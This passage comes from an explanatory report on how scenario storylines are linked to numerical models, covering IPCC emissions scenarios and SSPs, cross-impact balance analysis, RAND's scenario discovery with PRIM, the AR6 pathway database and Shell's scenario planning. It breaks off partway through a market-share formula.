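A second argument was about how to turn a phrase in the story into a number in the model. In several storylines poor countries catch up with rich ones, and A1 includes a substantial reduction in regional differences in income per person. The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Purchasing power parity makes poor countries look less poor than market exchange rates do, because it adjusts for the lower prices of food, rent and haircuts there.

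Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics office, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, complained to the IPCC in 2002 that the scenarios had used market exchange rates to compare countries' incomes. They argued that this exaggerated the initial gap between rich and poor countries, so the growth needed to close it was too high, and the emissions probably were too. A group of researchers who had worked on the scenarios answered that emissions depend on physical quantities such as energy use, which do not change with the unit used to measure income.

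In an invented example, a poor country has an income of $1,000 per person at market rates, or $3,000 at purchasing power parity, and emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per person. A rich country has an income of $30,000 per person on either measure and emits 10 tonnes. In the story, the poor country catches up completely, so its income per person has to grow thirtyfold at market rates but tenfold at purchasing power parity. If the modeller keeps emissions per dollar constant, the critics are right, because the poor country ends up emitting 30 tonnes per person if growth is measured at market rates and 10 if it is measured at purchasing power parity.

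But emissions per dollar also differ between the two measures. At market rates the poor country emits 1 kilogram per dollar, three times as much as the rich one. If its emissions per dollar converge as well, it ends at 10 tonnes. At purchasing power parity the two countries already emit the same amount per dollar, so the poor country again ends at 10 tonnes. The choice of measure therefore matters when a modeller lets incomes converge but not emissions per dollar. The IPCC's 2007 report on mitigation concluded that the choice does not appreciably affect projected emissions when modellers use it consistently, and that any differences are small compared with those caused by other assumptions, such as technological change.

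That largely settles the question for emissions. But someone who uses the same runs to estimate how many people will be able to afford air conditioning in 2050 needs the incomes themselves, which do depend on the measure.

### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

In the 2010s, climate researchers replaced the 2000 scenarios with five new narratives, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). SSP1 describes a turn towards sustainability, SSP2 a middle road, SSP3 regional rivalry, SSP4 deep inequality, and SSP5 rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. This time the researchers chose an odd number, with an obvious middle. They arranged the five by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a changing climate, so that both are hard in SSP3 and neither is in SSP1.

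The modelling teams received common population and GDP figures for each narrative at the start, so, unlike their predecessors, they did not have to reconcile them afterwards. The researchers also separated the story from the climate outcome. Each narrative describes a society without new climate policy. The modellers then add policies until the run reaches a chosen target for radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. A scenario name such as SSP1-2.6 combines a narrative (SSP1) with a target (2.6).

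This separation lets model results contradict a story more openly than the 2000 design did. Modellers can test whether the society in SSP3, with its weak institutions and little cooperation between countries, could hold forcing to 2.6 watts, which roughly means keeping warming below 2°C. None of the participating models found a solution. For the tighter target of 1.9 watts, which corresponds to 1.5°C, every participating team found a solution in SSP1, none did in SSP3, and results for the other narratives were mixed. Only SSP5 led to forcing as high as 8.5 watts, the level of the older pathway RCP8.5, which many readers have taken for a forecast.

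The researchers published these failures as results, leaving the infeasible pairs visibly empty and reporting how many of the teams that tried had succeeded. They also warned that "infeasible" means a model found no solution under its assumptions, not that the outcome is impossible in the real world. For example, a model may have no solution because it limits how fast power stations can close, but a government could exceed that limit.

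Empty cells can also distort averages. Suppose five models estimate the cost of a loose target at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 4 and 5% of GDP, an average of 2.4%. For a stricter target, the first three estimates double to 1, 2 and 3%, and the last two models find no solution. The average of the successful runs is now 2%, so the stricter target looks cheaper even though it was harder to meet in every model. Readers can see why if they know that only three of the five models succeeded.

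The IPCC now also uses "storyline" in a second sense. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, a physical climate storyline is a plausible, self-consistent course that a weather event or the climate itself could take. Researchers may take a storm that flooded a city and work out what the same storm would do in a warmer world. The 2000 storylines described societies and supplied the inputs for emissions models, whereas a physical storyline describes the atmosphere and often comes out of a climate model. Neither kind is assigned a probability. This report uses the word in its older sense.

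### What a model can check in a story

Advocates of story-and-simulation often promise that the model will check the story for consistency. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, observes that most of them don't explain what they mean by consistency or how the check works. Kosow distinguishes four levels of consistency that the literature often mixes together.

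| Level | Question | Can running the model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Do the parts of one story fit together? | Only for parts that have variables in the model |
| Consistency within a set | Do the stories share one scope, and does the same cause have the same effect in each? | Hardly, because the model applies its own causes to every story |
| Consistency between forms | Do the model's inputs match the words, and do its outputs? | Inputs no, since the model takes them as given. Outputs yes, where the story makes claims about things the model calculates |
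| Consistency of the underlying models | Do the storywriters and the modellers picture the system in the same way? | No, because people have to compare the two pictures |

The levels are Kosow's, and the last column follows from how models work. The model can't test a story's claim that regional rivalry weakens schools because it has no variables for that link. The spies and leaks in *AI 2027* go untested for the same reason.

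*Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios* defines a consistent storyline as one that contains nothing contradictory according to current knowledge, but adds that teams should not delete elements that only look contradictory. Its example is a scenario in which climate change cools parts of the lower atmosphere, which sounds like a mistake but need not be one. A panel that rewrote its story after every disagreement with the model could lose its most interesting ideas. Kosow left consistency with current knowledge out of the four levels to avoid judging open futures by the past and present, but found that it mattered a good deal to the people making and using the scenarios.

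### Scoring a story's internal consistency

Cross-impact balance analysis tests a storyline's internal consistency without a numerical model of the world. Experts list the main elements of the story and the forms each could take. They then judge, pair by pair, how strongly one development would promote or hinder another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A combination is consistent if the form chosen for each element has at least as much support from the other elements as any alternative form would.

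The invented example below has three elements, each with two possible forms. Each row shows how one development influences those in the columns.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Low population | High population | Coal | Clean energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Slow growth** | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Low population** | +1 | −1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| **High population** | −1 | +1 | | | +1 | −1 |
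| **Coal** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Clean energy** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Suppose a writer proposes a world of fast growth, low population and coal. To test it, an analyst adds up the rows for those three developments. Fast growth scores +1 and slow growth −1, so fast growth passes. Low population also passes, with +2 against −2 for high population. But coal scores −1 and clean energy +1, because the experts think rich societies pay for cleaner power. The story therefore fails on energy by two points. If the writer replaces coal with clean energy, every element passes. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other one that passes is slow growth, high population and coal.

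The result depends on the scores. If another expert thinks that fast growth raises demand for power faster than anyone can build clean plants, the effect of fast growth becomes +1 for coal and −1 for clean energy. The writer's original story then passes and the clean one fails. The method identifies the judgement the experts disagree on, though it can't settle who is right. That disagreement would probably be hard to spot in a page of fluent prose.

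Real applications need a computer. With 13 elements that can each take three forms, there are 3^13, or about 1.6 million, combinations.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the IPCC's 2000 scenarios. They found that the four main storylines vary widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The second finding is more serious for users, because a weak storyline can be repaired, but modelling the four chosen storylines would not have revealed a missing one. Kosow adds in a summary that the sample left out several fully consistent scenarios.

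This test can prove only so much, because Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines' assumptions after publication and their ranking depends on the influences they assigned. Schweizer's *Link Fellowship Report* describes the study as a use of "disaggregation", which means breaking one large judgement into many small ones that are easier to challenge but can still be wrong.

Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, responded to the study by recommending cross-impact balance analysis for the next round of climate scenarios. Kosow quotes Kemp-Benedict's complaint that texts on story-and-simulation give those responsible for the narratives almost no guidance beyond a dialogue with the model's output. Researchers then applied the method to the SSPs. They surveyed 25 experts to identify 13 factors that make it harder to cut emissions or to adapt, and used 19 expert elicitations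 (structured interviews that collect judgements) to establish how these factors influence one another. They kept the 1,000 most consistent of roughly 1.5 million combinations and used them to study which factors mattered most.

Models can need this kind of check as much as stories do. Song, Zhang and Lu, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, warn that energy models often combine technological, political and social assumptions that have not been checked for consistency. The resulting scenario can contradict itself even when its arithmetic is sound. It might, for instance, combine steeply rising carbon prices with weak, divided governments, and the equations would still balance because the model has no variable for governments. Song and colleagues propose screening the assumptions with cross-impact analysis before running the model.

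### One story against six models

The study of the British power system by Trutnevyte and colleagues tested consistency between forms, Kosow's third level. Central Co-ordination, the storyline that they translated into common targets for six models, made detailed claims about the electricity system up to 2050, so the models had plenty to contradict. Compared with the modelling results, the storyline:

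- overestimated how far demand for electricity would fall, how much wave and tidal power the country would build, and how irreplaceable carbon capture and storage would be;
- underestimated how hard it would be to balance supply and demand, how much back-up capacity the system would need, and the roles of nuclear power and of cables to the rest of Europe.

Several of these errors are linked. Wave and tidal power vary with the weather and the tides, so a system that relies on them needs more back-up, more trade with its neighbours, or both. A storywriter can mention a new tidal barrage in one paragraph and steady electricity supplies in another without noticing the conflict, but a model that matches supply with demand hour by hour has to include another source of power to fill the gaps.

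The error about carbon capture is of a different kind. Calling the technology "irreplaceable" means that no alternative would work, and a single run of a single model would be poor evidence against that claim. Testing it requires looking for other systems that would work without carbon capture, which is a good reason to use several models, as Trutnevyte and colleagues did.

They also drew up what they call a landscape of models, a map of the time spans, geographical scales and subjects in which each model is strong. A model that simulates individual hours may be right about back-up capacity but of little use for investment over thirty years. Without such a map, a team whose models disagree may be tempted to average them, or to trust the one that agrees with the story.

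The study compared the storyline with models that contain their own assumptions about costs and behaviour, so it does not show that the storyline was wrong about Britain. Where the two disagree, at least one must be mistaken, and the models are more reliable only on questions that their equations cover. Trutnevyte and colleagues conclude that storylines and models need to be linked repeatedly, with each informing the other.

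### How far the numbers move between rounds

Repeatedly linking stories and models can change the numbers a great deal. In European scenario projects that used story-and-simulation, researchers asked the stakeholders who had written the stories to estimate the model's parameters using fuzzy set theory, which handles words such as "high" mathematically by letting a number belong to a category to some degree.

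Suppose participants agree that a 10% rise in water use is clearly "moderate" and a 30% rise clearly "strong". A 20% rise is then half moderate and half strong. The same scale can turn words into numbers. If a rise in the story is a quarter moderate and three quarters strong, the modeller can enter 25% (a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 30). Because the participants have defined the words, the modeller no longer has to guess what they meant.

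The researchers reported that in every round the numbers in the models fully matched the words in the stories. Yet the values changed strongly from one round to the next. With the translation from words to numbers solved, it was easier to see that the participants kept changing their minds about both. The researchers concluded that a project needs at least two rounds, and preferably three or more, to bring its stories and models into line.

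This is awkward for any project that stops after the first round. Even if its story and inputs agree perfectly, the same people might have revised them substantially a few months later. When a story changes a lot between rounds, participants may have learned something from the model, or they may have adjusted the story to fit a model that was wrong. A record of what changed and why would help readers tell which happened, but the final version alone does not include one.

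### When the pictures underneath differ

Kosow used process documents and 32 interviews to score two projects that combined cross-impact balance analysis with numerical models, on a scale from 1 to 6. One was a demonstration for Germany's federal environment agency that covered Germany in 2030. The other produced four scenarios for the water supply of Lima, Peru, up to 2040.

Internal consistency was easy to achieve, since any scenario that the cross-impact rule accepts is consistent by that rule's definition. The German project scored 6 and the Lima project 5. Lima lost a point because, near the end, the team abandoned the cross-impact structure for one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the people who had helped write them. Kosow allows that scenario builders may have good reasons to accept an inconsistency.

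Consistency between the Lima stories and the numbers scored 4. The input data and the model's results roughly matched the general ideas of the stories, but Kosow calls this agreement at the level of appearance. The cross-impact matrix included explicit reasons why one development should lead to another, but the team's finished storylines and tables of numbers did not. Two descriptions can both include a growing city and a shrinking water supply but differ on whether the first causes the second.

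Matching the underlying models was harder still. It would have required both groups to compare their accounts of how the system works, element by element, and to change one or both where they differed. The Lima team made such comparisons only selectively and didn't record them systematically, and the project scored 2. The German team made none. Without such a comparison, a team whose story and model disagree can't tell whether one of them contains a mistake or whether they describe two different systems.

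## Models first: RAND's scenario discovery and the IPCC's selected pathways

A team can avoid many of these mismatches by running the model first and then writing a story that describes the runs. The story then can't contradict the model on anything the model calculates. RAND, where Herman Kahn had presented his early scenarios, began working this way in the early 2000s. The IPCC later did something similar on a larger scale, though it used its runs differently.

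### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. They were concerned with deep uncertainty, in which people dispute how a system works, don't know the key probabilities and disagree about which outcomes matter most (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). A plan built around one best estimate is then risky, because that estimate may be wrong.

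RAND's alternative, robust decision making, looks for plans that do acceptably well in many futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. Analysts instead run the model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Scenario discovery is the part of the method that describes those conditions in words.

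Suppose a city wants to know whether its water supply will last until 2050.

1. The city chooses a plan to test, which is to keep its present reservoirs and repair the leaks.
2. Analysts list the uncertain inputs and give each a range. Rainfall may change by anything from −20% to +10%, the population may grow by 0 to 3% a year, and water use per person and the price of imported water have ranges too.
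3. A computer draws 1,000 combinations from these ranges and runs the water model once for each.
4. The analysts define failure, for instance as shortages in more than one year in ten, and mark the runs that meet the definition. Suppose there are 200.
5. An algorithm searches for a simple region of the inputs that contains many of the failures. It finds one where rainfall drops by more than 11% and the population grows by more than 1.5% a year.
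6. The analysts name the region, perhaps "Dry and crowded", and describe it for the council.

The city may then add a water recycling plant to its plan and test the revised plan. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario in this method as a group of possible futures in which a proposed policy falls short of its aims. This is narrower than Kahn's sense of "scenario", because a region of model inputs contains no events or actors until somebody writes them in.

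### Peeling a box out of a thousand runs

The usual algorithm for the fifth step is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box of all 1,000 runs, 20% of which are failures. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If the wettest tenth of the runs contains 2 failures, removing it leaves 198 failures in 900 runs, or 22%. If the tenth with the slowest population growth contains 8, removing that leaves 192 in 900, or about 21%. The algorithm therefore removes the wettest runs and repeats the process on the remaining 900. After eighteen cuts of a tenth each, about 150 runs are left (1,000 × 0.9^18). The algorithm then checks whether putting any slice back would improve the box.

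Suppose the final box holds 150 runs and the plan fails in 120 of them. Two measures describe how well the box fits:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%

A story in which the plan fails when the city is dry and crowded therefore misses 80 of the 200 failures and is wrong about 30 of the 150 runs it describes. Even a story written from the runs fits them imperfectly, but here two percentages measure the fit, and readers of a storyline seldom get anything comparable.

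According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport modellers, coverage starts at 100% because the first box contains every run. As the algorithm shrinks the box, density rises and coverage falls. Analysts also want a box that people can understand, which limits how many inputs it can restrict. No box is best on all three counts, so someone has to choose one, and ter Horst and colleagues value the method for making that choice visible.

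CART, the main alternative to PRIM, repeatedly splits the runs in two to produce a tree of rules. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies scenario discovery to green urbanism and stress, reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density. But CART tends to need too many separate regions to turn into a few scenarios.

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert of RAND published one of the best-known applications in 2010. They examined a proposed requirement that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reruns the case with their data. Of 882 model runs, 89 were cases of interest, meaning the requirement was unusually costly. PRIM narrowed the runs to a box of 45, all of them costly, for a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%. But the box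 restricts six inputs, and few people could keep six conditions in mind at once.

An earlier point on the same path gives a box of 87 runs, 67 of them costly, for a coverage of 75% and a density of 77%. It restricts only four inputs. In these runs, biomass is scarce, the alternatives to it are expensive, fuel made from woody plants and grasses is expensive, and consumers hardly cut back when prices rise. Most people could follow a story built on these conditions, but it would be wrong about the 20 runs that meet them and are not costly.

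### The shape of the box and the ranges behind it

The edges of a PRIM box run parallel to the input axes, but the boundary between success and failure may not. The city's supply fails when demand exceeds it, so a very severe drought can cause failure even with modest growth, and rapid growth can cause it even in a mild drought. On a chart of rainfall against growth, the boundary would be a slanting line. A rectangular box would miss some failures and include some successes near the corner where drought and growth are mildest. One extension of PRIM rotates the axes first, which can fit such a boundary better, but the resulting rules combine several inputs and are harder to put into words.

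There is rather little evidence to guide the choice of algorithm. Ter Horst and colleagues found only four earlier comparisons, each with its own test cases and measures. They built a common set of artificial shapes with known answers and used it to test a newer method that can draw angled boundaries. The newer method did not outperform PRIM and CART.

A deeper problem is that the results depend on the ranges the analysts choose. If they had sampled population growth between 0 and 2% instead of 0 and 3%, the same box would hold about 75 runs instead of 150, even though nothing about the city had changed. Coverage and density would probably change too. These figures are shares of runs, and they can be read as probabilities only if the sampled ranges reflect how likely the inputs are.

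Analysts also usually draw the inputs independently. In a real drought people may water their gardens more, so low supply and high demand would tend to occur together, and independent draws would produce too few futures that combine them. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines this problem in the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for limited water. It compares four ways of sampling the hydrological inputs and warns that assumptions about their range and independence can affect which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust. If this happened, the story and the model would not visibly contradict each other, because both would rest on the same sample.

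Defenders of the method can reply that it finds a plan's weak points without probabilities, and that people who disagree about the likeliest future can still agree on where a plan fails. Probabilities are then needed only at the end, for a narrower question. Suppose the recycling plant would cost the city $15 million and save it $50 million in any future where the old plan fails. If the runs inside the box are equally likely, and so are those outside it, the plant saves an average of $40 million inside (80% of 50) and about $4.7 million outside (80 failures in 850 runs). It is worth building if the chance of a dry and crowded future exceeds about 29%. Council members can argue over whether the chance is above or below 29% without agreeing on a rainfall forecast. This is a good answer, though the 29% figure still depends on how the analysts sampled within the box.

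### Three thousand pathways and a test of the recent past

For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC collected runs that other researchers had already made. *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of 3,131 scenarios that modelling teams submitted during a 22-month open call. Of these, 2,266 covered the whole world.

The IPCC's writers then vetted the global runs by checking whether they matched the recent past. Kikstra and colleagues (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*, list the criteria and the number of runs that missed each one. The writing team set the ranges by expert judgement. (An exajoule, or EJ, is a billion billion joules.)

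| Quantity | Reference value | Accepted range | Runs out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO2 emissions, 2019 | 44.3 billion tonnes | ±40% | 23 |
| CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, 2019 | 37.6 billion tonnes | ±20% | 55 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | ±20% | 139 |
| Change in fossil and industrial CO2, 2010–2020 | none | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| CO2 captured from energy use, 2020 | none | 0 to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
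| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 EJ | ±20% | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 EJ | ±30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 EJ | ±50% | 377 |

A run had to meet every criterion for which it reported a figure, and 1,686 did. The 580 that failed included runs left over from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, some of which assumed that the world had begun drastic emissions cuts in 2015. More runs failed on solar and wind power than on any other criterion, even though its accepted range was proportionally the widest.

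These criteria test only where a run starts. The IPCC also checked some future values, such as whether a run captured more than 2 billion tonnes of CO2 from energy use in 2030. It flagged the 183 runs that did as potentially problematic but did not exclude them for that reason. Passing the vetting therefore shows that a run resembles the world of 2020, but it shows very little about whether its later decades are believable.

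To estimate warming, the IPCC also needed emissions up to 2100, including methane and land-use emissions, and 1,202 of the vetted runs had enough data. Software filled in minor gases that were missing from a run. Kikstra and colleagues explain that the IPCC did not fill in major gases, such as methane, because the software's estimates might not fit the run's storyline. The resulting warming estimate would then be for a scenario that the modellers never described.

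### Seven runs chosen to carry stories

The IPCC's writers picked seven of these runs as illustrative pathways. They first wrote short storylines from themes across the assessment, such as heavy reliance on renewables or a slow start to emission cuts. They then filtered the database for runs that fitted each storyline, applied stricter vetting, and made a final choice. The storylines came after the runs but before the selection, so the method falls between story-and-simulation and scenario discovery. Unlike a team that sends its storyline to modellers, the IPCC's writers could not ask for a run that fitted better.

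| Pathway | Storyline | Model | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurPol | Current policies continue and strengthen only gradually | GCAM | About 3 to 4°C by 2100 |
| ModAct | Countries meet their 2020 pledges, then act moderately | IMAGE | More likely than not below 3°C |
| IMP-GS | Action starts slowly and strengthens gradually | WITCH | Likely below 2°C |
| IMP-Neg | Heavy reliance on removing CO2 from the air | COFFEE | Peaks around 2060, falls below 1.5°C just after 2100 |
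| IMP-Ren | Rapid growth of renewables and electrification | REMIND-MAgPIE | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot |
| IMP-LD | Efficient use of resources and low demand | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot |
| IMP-SP | Sustainable development with less inequality | REMIND-MAgPIE | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot |

Of the seven illustrative pathways, only IMP-Ren and IMP-SP come from the same model, in slightly different versions. If IMP-LD needs less carbon removal than IMP-Neg, the difference may come partly from the storyline and partly from the model. The 2000 scenarios had harmonised runs that helped readers separate the two. Readers can't do this with the seven pathways alone, although the database contains other runs from the same models.

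By the IPCC's own definitions, IMP-Neg's temperature path belongs with the runs that stay below 2°C throughout. The IPCC instead grouped it with those that exceed 1.5°C by a good margin and then return, because it behaves more like them, and explained this in a note. "Neg" refers to net negative emissions, but the run's name in the database ends in "lowBECCS". BECCS is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, one of the main ways such models remove CO2. Both labels may be fair, since "low" probably refers to other runs in the same study and there are other ways to remove carbon. But a reader who saw only "Neg" would expect a quite different world from a reader who saw only "lowBECCS".

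### A pile of runs is not a set of odds

The IPCC did not assess how likely any of the illustrative pathways is, and their likelihood can't be inferred from the numbers of runs in the database. Riahi and colleagues call the database an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it holds whatever teams happened to submit, not a designed sample. One project, ENGAGE, supplied 591 of the 1,202 runs with warming estimates, or 49%.

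Five runs with emissions of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a median of 30. If the team behind the lowest run submits four more versions of it, each with emissions close to 10, the median of the nine runs falls to about 10, even though the new versions add no information about the future.

Of the 1,202 runs, 541 (45%) keep warming below 2°C with a probability above 67%. The database contains many low-emission runs because researchers wanted to know how the world could meet the Paris Agreement's goals, so the 45% share does not measure how likely such a path is. Runs that extend the policies in force at the end of 2020 lead to median warming of 2.2 to 3.5°C by 2100.

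The 67% is the chance of staying below 2°C if emissions follow a given path. The IPCC estimated this chance by feeding each path's emissions into simplified climate models hundreds or thousands of times, with different values for properties such as the climate's sensitivity to CO2. It does not estimate how likely the world is to follow the path.

The IPCC warned against reading the spread of runs as likelihood, but its presentation makes that hard to avoid. It reports that low-carbon sources supply 88% (69–97%) of primary energy by 2100 in the pathways that limit warming to 2°C or less. The bracketed range looks like a confidence interval, but it describes the submitted runs. The IPCC chose not to correct the imbalance with formal weights, because weighting requires a view of what a fair sample of possible futures would look like, and nobody has one. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't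 make the medians easier to interpret.

The next assessment is likely to have the same problem. In its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, IAMC, the consortium of modelling teams, invites colleagues to submit runs to an open database for the Seventh Assessment's authors and other researchers. Anyone will be able to inspect the runs, but modelling teams will still decide which ones to submit.

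### When the words outrun the runs

A story written from model runs leaves out whatever the model leaves out. According to Riahi and colleagues, nearly all the runs omit the effect of climate change on economic growth, mostly for methodological reasons. A story based on a run with 3°C of warming may therefore describe an economy that the warming has hardly touched, in which case it would agree with the model but both would probably be wrong.

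Writers can also unknowingly put back what the model leaves out. The storylines for IMP-Neg and IMP-Ren both include a successful international climate policy regime. The models represent politics only crudely, and modellers typically impose a carbon price or a limit on total emissions. A run therefore shows what would follow if governments all acted, but it is not evidence that they would.

The IPCC partly addressed this. After collecting the runs, it compared the pace of change in each with thresholds for what had proved feasible in the past or seemed feasible from the literature. It assessed geophysical, technological, economic, institutional and socio-cultural change separately, and concluded that institutions and economics posed bigger obstacles than technology or geophysics. This brings politics back in as a separate judgement that readers can dispute, which is more informative than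 a storyline in which cooperation simply succeeds.

Naming a box carries the same risk on a smaller scale. "Dry and crowded" goes beyond the two conditions it seems to summarize, because the model has only a growth rate, and a fast-growing city with plenty of land need not be crowded. "Climate refugees" would be worse, because it fits the same 150 runs but adds a cause for the growth, which in the model could equally come from births. A council member can catch this if the two conditions are printed beside the name, but may otherwise start planning for refugees.

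## Shell: stories kept apart from forecasts

Shell's planners judged a scenario by whether managers thought differently after hearing it, so they used numbers differently from the IPCC and RAND. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, explained how this came about in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. The first, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, is unusually frank, since much of it is about scenarios that failed.

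### Four sound scenarios and no decisions

In 1965 Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that the oil business would keep growing as before. A 1967 forecast from this system put energy demand in 2000, outside the communist countries, at 485 EJ. Actual demand was about 325 EJ, according to Shell's guide to its World Energy Model (2017).

Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company. Two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's control of the oil market, gave four combinations. Each pointed to an obvious strategy, and the strategies conflicted.

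The group's top managers could not use the first set of scenarios prepared for them either, although it covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was internally consistent. One scenario continued the existing plans. In the second, the tax taken by oil-producing governments tripled. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power.

Wack thought Shell's managers could handle uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling. For those decisions they had geological theory and the record of similar rock formations to guide them. The scenarios, however, only listed things that might happen, which left the managers with no basis for judging between the possibilities.

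### Rain that has already fallen

Wack's remedy was to separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, one can predict that the flood will reach the foothills within two days and Benares about a week after the rain.

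From the numbers behind their failed scenarios, Shell's planners came to see a tight oil market as close to inevitable. They had previously treated it as one possibility among several. Iran's years of remaining oil (its reserves divided by its annual production) fell steeply in all four scenarios, so Wack's team concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and try to raise prices out of national interest. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend in every scenario except the low-growth one, so it too had reason to leave oil in the ground.

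A result that holds in every scenario is stronger than a result from one, but only with respect to the assumptions that differ between scenarios. All four scenarios assumed that producer governments would take more tax after renegotiating their agreement with the oil companies in 1975, so a result common to all four could not show whether that assumption was right.

### Numbers that ruled a story out

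In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply is disrupted in 1975, and the three versions differ in whether private companies, governments or nobody solves the problem. In the B family there is somehow enough oil. The planners did not believe the B family, but they quantified it in volumes, prices and effects on individual countries to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

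One B scenario, which the planners nicknamed "three miracles", required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. The first miracle was that every oil province would yield the reserves needed. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance, so if the chances were independent, the probability of even three provinces all succeeding was less than 3% (0.3^3). The second was that every producer would willingly run down its reserves for money it couldn't spend, and the third was that no war, accident or surge in demand would ever require spare capacity.

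This won over top management, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on it. Wack decided that the planners' real product was the picture of the world in each manager's head. In 1973 they dropped the B family and put the disruption into every main scenario. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They also simulated an oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn, so Shell prepared for a deeper slump than it otherwise would have.

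Wack considered the 1973 scenarios a success, but added that the oil embargo that October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the scenarios were not the only reason managers were persuaded. *strategy+business* notes that Shell, like most companies, found it hard to turn its scenarios into decisions. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) says Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had far more impact because senior leaders had a larger part in them. Even then, Shell had to train people and redesign its planning system before the practice became established.

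Wack's second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist who has just presented six scenarios that Wack calls "impenetrable". Wack later called his own 1972 set clumsy because it also had six scenarios, which he thought far too many, and none had a proper name. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes Wack as saying that the purpose of scenarios is to anticipate risks and to discover options that a company did not know it had. He thought discovering options was more important in the long run.

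By 1973 Wack's team at Shell was forecasting a rapid rise in oil prices as a certainty, and left open only when it would happen, how far prices would rise and how everyone would react. The forecast was correct about the event, although the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption two years too late. Harvard Business Review wrote in 2013 that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", but this is true only of the parts that vary from one scenario to the next. The first place to look for the forecast in a set of scenarios is therefore whatever is the same in all of them.

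### From "the enemy of thought" to a test

Shell's planners disagreed about models from the start. According to Shell's guide, Wack called modelling "the enemy of thought", while his colleague Ted Newland thought numbers were essential to show that the ideas were carefully worked out. In 1974 the team tried a global energy model with 3,000 equations, which took 20 hours to run on a mainframe. The model won little support because its internal links were unclear. Shell's scenarios in the 1980s were mostly stories, with simple calculations for oil.

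Work on the World Energy Model began in 2005. Martin Haigh, its lead developer, told ORTEC, a contractor that works on the model, that the scenarios team felt it had to improve because others were getting better at quantified energy outlooks. Shell first used the model for a pair of scenarios in 2008. The model calculates annual energy use up to 2100 for 82 countries and several grouped regions.

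1. The team turns its story into 75 inputs. These cover population, economic growth, environmental pressures, technology, available resources and people's choices.
2. The model estimates how much of each energy service people want, such as kilometres of travel. Demand rises quickly once average income passes about $4,000 a year and slows at around $15,000.
3. It uses the efficiency of cars, boilers and factories to convert services into energy.
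4. It divides that energy among carriers such as petrol and electricity, and then divides each carrier among sources such as oil and wind.
5. It checks the result against limits on supply, including how fast companies can build new plants. If demand exceeds a limit, the model reallocates it.
6. The team compares the results with the story and changes the inputs, the story or both.

The fourth step shows how a story gets into the arithmetic. The model assumes that not everyone buys the cheapest option, and uses a formula called multinomial logit to turn cost differences into market shares. With two options, the first one's share is

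share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d))

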